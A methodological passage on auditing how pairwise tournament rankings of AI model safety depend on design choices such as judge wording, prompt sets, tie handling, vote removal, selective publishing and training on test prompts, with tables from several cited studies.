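The developer should label the topics before the tournament if possible. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* describes a method for inferring hidden orderings from unlabelled choices. In the paper's simulations, the method recovered up to four orderings accurately but became less reliable with five. An inferred ordering also has no topic label, so a buyer can't tell whether it applies to their prompts.

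### Tiers

A developer who doesn't want to choose between A, B and C can put them in one tier. Every model in a higher tier has to beat every model in a lower one. If no pair is exactly even, the developer can find the tiers from the Copeland counts:

1. Sort the K models by the number of opponents they beat.
2. For each k, add up the counts of the top k models.
3. Draw a line below them if the total equals k(k − 1)/2 + k(K − k).

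The first part of the formula counts the pairs among the top k models, since each pair gives one of them a win. The rest counts the wins they need to beat every model below them. Suppose D and E join the example, A, B and C all beat both of them, and D beats E. The win counts for A to E are then 3, 3, 3, 1 and 0. The top three add up to 9, which matches 3 + 6, so A, B and C form the first tier. D and E each form their own tier below it.

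Adding exact copies of a model doesn't change which of the original models share a tier, but one surprising result can. If E beats A, even by 51–49, the win counts become 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, no line can divide the models, and all five share a tier. The developer should repeat that pairing on new prompts before merging tiers because of such a result.

Anyone who publishes tiers should also explain why the models in each tier are grouped together. Two models may share a tier because there isn't enough data to separate them, and more matches will help with that. More matches won't resolve a confirmed cycle, so the developer needs another basis for choosing, such as each model's plain failure rate.

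### Filtering out inconsistent comparisons

The remaining option is to remove the comparisons that form cycles and rank the models on what is left. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, propose a method that works prompt by prompt:

1. Have a language model write several paraphrases of each prompt.
2. Compare every pair of models on every wording.
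3. For each wording, count the cycles of three and four models, leaving out cycles that consist entirely of ties.
4. Keep the wordings with the fewest cycles and fit Bradley–Terry to those results.

They tested it with 20 models on the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a benchmark of general conversation. Each question had its original wording and four paraphrases, which made 50 wordings in each of eight categories. The filter kept the 25 least cyclic wordings in each category. The table shows the average Spearman correlation with the Chatbot Arena ranking, converted from the distances in the paper.

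| Method | GPT-5 as judge | Prometheus as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered, then Bradley–Terry | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Unfiltered, then Bradley–Terry | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Unfiltered, ranked by wins | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Filtered, at most two wordings per question | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The improvement over the unfiltered fit is modest. With GPT-5 as the judge, nearly all of it came from the extraction and writing categories, and the humanities ranking became worse. Agreement with Arena may also overstate the improvement. Arena publishes a single order, so removing results that don't fit any single order may raise agreement even if those results were correct.

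When Huang and colleagues limited the filter to two wordings per question, so that it couldn't concentrate on a few questions, its advantage with GPT-5 disappeared (last row of the table). This suggests that the filter had helped with GPT-5 mainly by dropping troublesome questions, and much less by finding better wordings of the same ones.

Filtering removes error when the judge causes the cycle. If a judge's verdicts on three fixed answers form a cycle, they can't all follow one consistent standard of safety. If the cycle disappears when the judge sees the answers in both orders or uses a stricter rubric, it is reasonable to replace the original verdicts. Discarding the prompt is riskier, because judges may be least consistent on the prompts where models fail in different ways.

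Suppose a developer tests two models on 1,000 prompts and the filter drops the most cyclic half.

| | Failures on all 1,000 prompts | Failures on the 500 kept | Failure rate before | Failure rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 10 | 4% | 2% |
| Model B | 25 | 20 | 2.5% | 4% |

Model B is safer on the full set, but model A looks safer after filtering, because 30 of model A's 40 failures were on prompts that confused the judge.

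In attack matches, a cycle may reflect a real weakness, such as a defence that stops most attackers but fails against one. Filtering out the cycle hides that weakness from the developer. Paraphrasing the prompts can hide weaknesses too, because an attack often depends on its exact wording and may not work when reworded. In safety tournaments, having a person judge the inconsistent prompts again is better than deleting them. If the developer does filter, the report should give the ranking with and without the removed prompts, along with each model's failures on them.

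## Checking how far a safety ranking depends on the design

Readers can judge the effect of filtering out inconsistent prompts only if they see the ranking with and without the filter. A developer can test every other design choice in a tournament the same way, by changing that choice, keeping the rest fixed, and recording which models change places.

### The audit step by step

1. Run the tournament as planned and store every answer and verdict, along with the prompt, the presentation order and the judge.
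2. Resample the prompts about a thousand times without changing the design, and refit the ratings each time. For each pair of models, note how often the lower-ranked one finishes ahead. This is the noise level.
3. Change one choice, refit, and record every model's position.
4. If two models have swapped, compute how far the gap between them moved in each resample. If the middle 95% of these movements lies on one side of zero, the design choice moved the models. Otherwise, chance could explain the swap.
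5. Return to the original design and repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next choice.
6. Change the two most influential choices together, because their effects may not simply add up.

| Choice | Change to try | New work needed |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | Leave out each model in turn | None |
| Prompts | Leave out each topic, then try a second prompt set | New answers and verdicts for the second set |
| Judge wording | Rephrase the question without changing its meaning | New verdicts |
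| Schedule | Replay other schedules from the stored verdicts | None, after a round-robin |
| Rating rule | Compare win shares with Bradley–Terry, and count ties differently | None |
| Votes | Remove the few most influential verdicts | None |

Judging is the most expensive step. For the thin round-robin of 20 models described earlier, each new wording requires another 32,200 judge calls, so a developer may want to test the wordings on a random subset of prompts first.

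### Changing the entrants

If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, leaving out one AI model would not change the order of the others. In the running example, the balanced round-robin ranks the models A, B, C, but leaving out B puts C ahead of A because C wins 60% of the matches between them.

Chang and colleagues tested the opposite change by adding models to an EigenBench tournament on kindness. They rescaled the scores so that those of the four original models stayed comparable.

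| Model | Original four | With Claude 3.5 Haiku | With Claude 4 Sonnet | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1564 | 1565 | 1575 | 1574 |
| Grok 4 | 1501 | 1499 | 1486 | 1478 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1482 | 1484 | 1477 | 1487 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 1424 | 1423 | 1428 | 1428 |

Grok 4 leads GPT-4.1 by 19 points before the two new models are added and trails it by 9 points afterward. According to the table, adding either one alone does not reverse the order.

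The "With Claude 4 Sonnet" column may have Grok 4 and GPT-4.1 swapped. The same paper gives separate scores for the five models in that column, with GPT-4.1 ahead of Grok 4. After the same rescaling, those scores match the column to within a point if the two names are exchanged. If the mistake is in the table above, adding Claude 4 Sonnet was enough to reverse the two models, and adding Claude 3.5 Haiku made almost no difference. This seems more likely than a mistake in the separate scores, because Haiku also changed little when it joined the original four models.

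The published scores have no confidence intervals, so the swap could also be noise. If it is real, the scores don't show its cause. Every EigenBench entrant is also a judge, so adding a model changes both the contestants and the judges. A developer can separate these effects by adding the new model first only as a contestant, then only as a judge.

The system prompt, which gives a model standing instructions, is part of the entrant too. Chang and colleagues combined five language models with five prompted personas, including a neutral one, and the persona explained 79% of the variation in scores. In another test, Llama 3.1 8B came last of six entrants judged on a list of criteria for being loving, while a copy of the same model with those criteria in its prompt came first. A safety ranking of models under their default prompts may therefore not apply to a product that uses its own system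 prompt.

### Changing the prompts

The choice of prompts affected EigenBench's scores more than the choice of entrants did. Chang and colleagues ranked five models on kindness using three sets of scenarios: questions from Reddit, moral dilemmas written by a language model, and opening messages that volunteers had sent to chatbots.

| Model | Reddit questions | Moral dilemmas | Chatbot messages |
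|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1567 (1) | 1543 (1) | 1568 (1) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1530 (2) | 1538 (2) | 1460 (3) |
| GPT-4.1 | 1478 (3) | 1433 (5) | 1403 (5) |
| Grok 4 | 1468 (4) | 1493 (3) | 1559 (2) |
| DeepSeek v3 | 1419 (5) | 1468 (4) | 1448 (4) |

Grok 4 rises from fourth place on the Reddit questions to second on the chatbot messages, a gain of 91 points. (If the swapped names are in this table instead, it rises from third.) Three of the ten model pairs change order between those two sets. Gemini 2.5 Pro always comes first, but its lead shrinks to 5 points on the dilemmas and 9 on the chatbot messages.

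These orders are all valid measures of different things. A developer of a chat assistant has more reason to use the chatbot messages than an average of all three sets.

Rewording the criteria had a smaller effect. Five models each wrote a constitution for conservatism from the same ten principles, and no model's score had a standard deviation above 16 points across the five versions. The researchers found no sign that a model scored better under the version it wrote. Still, 16 points is nearly as much as Grok 4's original lead over GPT-4.1, so rewording could change the order of models with close scores.

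### Changing the judge's wording

Three studies from 2026 measured how far safety rankings depend on judging and scoring. All three rank models by failure rates or average safety scores, so the instability they found arose without a tournament. A tournament that used the same prompts and judges could have the same instability, and its schedule and rating rule could increase it.

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' answers to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every answer under 12 prompts that shared one definition of harm. The prompts differed in whether they asked the judge to check each claim separately or give an overall verdict, and in whether they gave it an expert persona. Each of the four combinations had three wordings.

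| Model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Positions, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 3–4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 3–5 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 4–5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 6 |

The rates changed far more than the order. DeepSeek V3 looked almost three times as harmful under one wording as under another, but always came last. The mean Kendall correlation between the 12 rankings was 0.89, so on average less than one of the 15 pairs of models changed places between two rankings.

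The only outright reversals were between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and its two neighbours, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the judge, and it may have judged its own answers differently when the wording changed. The main experiment had no other judge, so its results can't show whether this happened.

Zhang also resampled the 400 requests and counted how often at least two of the 12 wordings ordered a pair of models differently. This happened in 83.6% of resamples for GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 67.9% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These percentages overstate the effect of any single rewording, because a resample counts if any two wordings disagree, and adding wordings can raise the figure but not lower it.

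Only DeepSeek V3's last place is stable. The paper also describes the safest position as stable, but its table gives a reversal rate of 51.5% for GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2.

Copyright requests caused most of the variation. The rate of harmful verdicts on them varied by 39.6 percentage points between wordings, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. They make up a quarter of HarmBench, so they could shift the overall rate by about 10 points. The other six categories together could shift it by less than 3 points. A developer who cares about weapons or cybercrime should check whether leaving out the copyright requests changes the ranking.

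Rankings agreed less when Zhang divided the 12 prompts among three judge models. The mean correlation fell to 0.74, which corresponds to about two swapped pairs out of 15. Each judge had different prompts, so the drop could come from the judges, the wording or both. Without human labels, the study also can't show which wording is most accurate.

### Crossing prompt sets with scoring methods

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the effect of prompts from the effect of scoring. They applied the scoring method of each of five safety benchmarks to the prompts of all five, which made 25 combinations. Thirteen open models answered each prompt once, and all five methods scored the same answers.

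The scoring method could change the results substantially. On prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, the benchmark's own method marked 97% of answers unsafe, while the other four methods marked between 12% and 45%. The researchers left that method out of the rankings because it marked nearly every answer unsafe.

Across the remaining 20 combinations, the models at the ends of the ranking were fairly steady. Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest, and two models modified to stop refusing requests stayed among the four least safe. WiroAI-Finance, a model fine-tuned for finance, spanned nine positions, and two other models fine-tuned for medicine and finance spanned six each. The seven models that ranked, on average, in the middle and upper-middle for safety all had a larger spread than the other six.

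Switching the scoring method changed a model's unsafe rate more than switching the prompts did, with a median standard deviation of 15.5 versus 9.9 percentage points. But this held for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. With so few benchmarks, one unusual method or prompt set could determine which appears to matter more.

Agreement also depended on the kind of harm. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on concrete harms such as fraud, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate. A stable overall order can hide an unstable one in a category such as privacy, so a developer should repeat the audit for each category that matters to the decision.

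### Changing how ambiguous answers count

Judges can't classify every answer as safe or harmful. A small model may reply with nonsense, or describe a crime without helping anyone commit it. Suppose two models get the following verdicts, and the developer converts them into scores out of 100.

| | Safe | Ambiguous | Harmful | Score if ambiguous counts as 0 | As ½ | As 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
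| **Model X** | 50% | 10% | 40% | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| **Model Y** | 30% | 60% | 10% | 30 | 60 | 90 |

X looks safer if ambiguous answers count as harmful, and Y looks safer if they count as half safe or fully safe. Let *S* be the share of safe answers, *H* the share of harmful ones, and *c* the value of an ambiguous answer, from 0 to 1. The score is:

*S* + *c*(1 − *S* − *H*) = (1 − *c*)*S* + *c*(1 − *H*)

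A model with more safe answers and fewer harmful ones than its rival therefore scores higher for every *c*, and also if the developer drops the ambiguous answers. Only pairs in which one model has both more safe and more harmful answers need further checking.

Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, found that this choice can change the order of an entire ranking. They tested 26 models of up to four billion parameters on five benchmarks and recomputed the safety rankings with ambiguous answers either left out or counted as 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1. They also compared two judges on two of the benchmarks for 16 of the models.

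| Benchmark | Judge | Ambiguous answers | Average distance between best and worst position |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | GPT-4o | 55% | 7.4 places |
| HarmBench | Llama 3.1 405B | 47% | 4.5 places |
| Simple Safety Tests | GPT-4o | 6% | 0.8 places |
| Simple Safety Tests | Llama 3.1 405B | 3% | 1.2 places |

The two judges gave the same verdict on 75% of the HarmBench answers. Only 4% were rated safe by one judge and harmful by the other, so most of their disagreements were about whether an answer was ambiguous.

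Larger models are less likely to have this problem because they produce fewer incoherent answers. The equivalent choice in a tournament is how to handle ties and matches in which both models fail. This matters even for strong models, as the earlier example of rare failures shows.

Shaik and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's average score by its share of unambiguous answers. Under this rule, a model that only produces harmless nonsense scores zero, the same as a model that complies with every harmful request. Publishing the three shares separately avoids that problem.

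### Changing the schedule and the rating rule

None of the studies cited here keeps a set of safety judgments fixed and varies only the schedule. The nearest evidence concerns other traits. Xu and colleagues compared 20 baselines on general quality, and Ajayi and Mitra tested Swiss schedules on jokes.

A developer can run the missing experiment, which tests how far a safety ranking depends on the tournament design, using the results of one full round-robin. With ten models, 200 prompts and both presentation orders, the round-robin takes 18,000 judge calls.

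1. Fit ratings to all the verdicts and record the order.
2. Replay each alternative schedule, using only the stored verdicts for the matches it would have chosen.
3. For each schedule, draw the same number of verdicts at random from all the pairs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and compare the resulting orders with the full one.

The random draws show how much the ranking changes because there are fewer matches. Any further change under a Swiss system or a fixed baseline comes from the choice of opponents.

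To check how far the ranking depends on the rating rule, the developer only has to refit the ratings to the existing results. After a balanced round-robin, Bradley–Terry and win shares give the same order, so it is more useful to vary the treatment of ties. After an uneven schedule, the developer should also compare weighted and unweighted fits.

### Removing a few votes

A ranking based on tens of thousands of votes can still depend on very few of them. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes swapped the top two models. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

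Trying every combination of votes would take far too long, so the method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the votes that most support the leader, and refits the Bradley–Terry model to confirm that the two swap places. It starts with the closest pairs and takes less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* by Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) extends the method to adding votes, reversing votes and removing models. The table shows how many votes had to change in each study to replace the top model.

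| Data | Votes | Removed (Huang, Shen and colleagues) | Removed (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Reversed (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, language-model judge | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, expert votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |

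The two studies disagree sharply on WebDev Arena. Different treatment of ties may explain part of this, but the search is also approximate. It finds a set of votes large enough to change the ranking, but a smaller set might also do so. A developer should therefore report the result as an upper limit on the number of votes needed.

The percentage of matches that must be removed to reverse a ranking needs to be compared with ordinary sampling error. Suppose two models play *n* matches without ties. A lead is just significant at 95% confidence when the leader has about 1.96√*n* more wins than losses, and removing slightly more than that number of wins reverses it. That is 62 wins in 1,000 matches, or 6.2%, but only 438 in 50,000, or 0.9%. A fixed threshold of 1% would therefore class some statistically significant leads as fragile in any large tournament. On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes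 was enough to swap the top two models, so they were practically tied.

Requiring a clear difference between two models makes their ranking harder to overturn. Oyarhoseini and colleagues repeated their search with a stricter rule: the lower-ranked model had to rise until its whole confidence interval lay above its rival's. This took about 13 times as many changes on average. Thirty random changes to the Chatbot Arena votes hardly affected the order, while thirty carefully chosen reversals changed the order of about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models.

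Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was more robust because it has expert judges and carefully written questions. But it also has only six models, compared with 64 in the Chatbot Arena data, and the top two models in a small field are likely to be further apart. We can't tell from this comparison how much each difference contributed.

The two decisive Chatbot Arena votes were both surprising losses by GPT-4-1106-preview, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Under Bradley–Terry, an unexpected result has more influence on the ratings than an expected one. If a model is expected to win 95% of its matches against an opponent, a loss to that opponent lowers its rating almost twice as much as a loss to an equally rated one.

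Such a vote may be a careless click on a general leaderboard, but in a safety tournament it may record the one time a normally careful model gave dangerous instructions. The developer should have a person read the most influential matches and correct only the verdicts that are wrong.

### Selective entry and retired models

A provider can also influence a ranking by deciding which results to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let providers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models also compete on Chatbot Arena.

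Publishing the best of several scores overstates a model's strength even if all the versions are equally good. If each rating has a standard error of 10 Elo points, the highest of two will be about 6 points too high on average, the highest of ten about 15, and the highest of fifty about 22.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the site itself. They entered the same model twice under different names, and the two entries scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

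LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. It notes that the two identical entries had overlapping confidence intervals, and estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. It also argues that testing helps providers find versions that really are better, and that the bias disappears as new votes arrive.

The 17-point gap between identical models is normal sampling error, but a provider that can hide the lower score benefits from that error. New votes correct the overstatement, but slowly if the old votes still count. With 3,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones, about 60% of it would remain. Discarding the votes used to choose which score to show removes it at once.

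*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena's policy as of April 2026, still allows a provider to test several versions of a model privately. Arena marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until it has received enough votes after release. A safety tournament should also publish the results of every version tested, as Singh and colleagues recommend. Otherwise, a provider could test ten snapshots for harmlessness and publish only the result of the one that happened to get the easiest prompts.

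Retiring models can change a ranking too. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped receiving matches, while the site's code listed only 47 as retired. They simulated four models on two kinds of task. B beat D 90% of the time on the first kind and 20% on the second. Matches were mostly on the first kind at the start and later shifted to the second. When D retired halfway through, B ranked higher than it would have if D had stayed, because B kept its early wins against D and avoided the later losses.

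Safety prompts change as people discover new attacks, so this problem could easily arise on a long-running safety leaderboard. The organiser can rerun retired models on the new prompts, or rank only models that have been tested on the same prompts.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed one influential model from the real Chatbot Arena data. That model accounted for 6.2% of the matches, and without it 28 models changed position, one of them by ten places. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, but its weighting of matches can't supply results that a provider never published or matches that a retired model never played.

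### Training on the test

Providers that know the prompts can train for them. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from 0% to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell slightly. LMArena objects that the gain might not carry over to human votes, because the test uses 500 fixed prompts and a language-model judge. Many safety tournaments also use fixed prompts and a language-model judge, so the result is still relevant to them.

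*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* by Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) examines which way of combining results is hardest to exploit. For each model, the researchers calculated how many tasks its developer would have to train on to reach first place, assuming that training on a task produces a perfect score on it. They used two capability benchmarks, not safety data. The table gives the median number of tasks across all models.

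| Rule for combining tasks | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority of tasks against every rival | 29 | 12 |
| Average win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Average win rate was the hardest to exploit on both benchmarks. An average of scores counts the full margin when a perfect score is far above the leader's, but an average win rate gives no extra credit for the size of a win, so a weak model has to win on almost every task.

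The advantage is less clear for the models most likely to cheat successfully, which already rank near the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.49% of models could reach first place by training on five tasks or fewer under average win rate, compared with 0.33% under the majority rule. The intervals overlap, so neither rule is clearly harder to cheat.

Average win rates also depend on which models enter, as the earlier examples with copied models showed, and this analysis leaves that weakness out. Huang, Shen and colleagues describe earlier work in which adding many models slightly weaker than a chosen one raised the chosen model's rank. The organiser of a round-robin should therefore limit near-identical entries as well as keeping the prompts secret.

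### What a published safety ranking should disclose

- The exact question and instructions given to the judge, the judge's version, and how often people agreed with its verdicts.
- The version and system prompt of every entrant, including private versions and models that withdrew or retired.
- The source of the prompts, the number of different prompts, and whether any provider had access to them.
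- The rule that chose the pairings, and the number of matches between each pair of models.
- The full win-rate matrix, with separate counts of ties and of matches in which both models failed.
- The rating rule, including its treatment of ties, presentation order and uneven pairings.
- Each model's plain failure rate with a confidence interval, overall and for each kind of harm.
- Each model's best and worst position in the audit, the change that caused each, and how much positions moved when only the prompts were resampled.
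- Any prompts or votes that the organiser removed, with the reason and the ranking before removal.
- The stored verdicts, so that other people can repeat the audit, with dangerous answers withheld where necessary.
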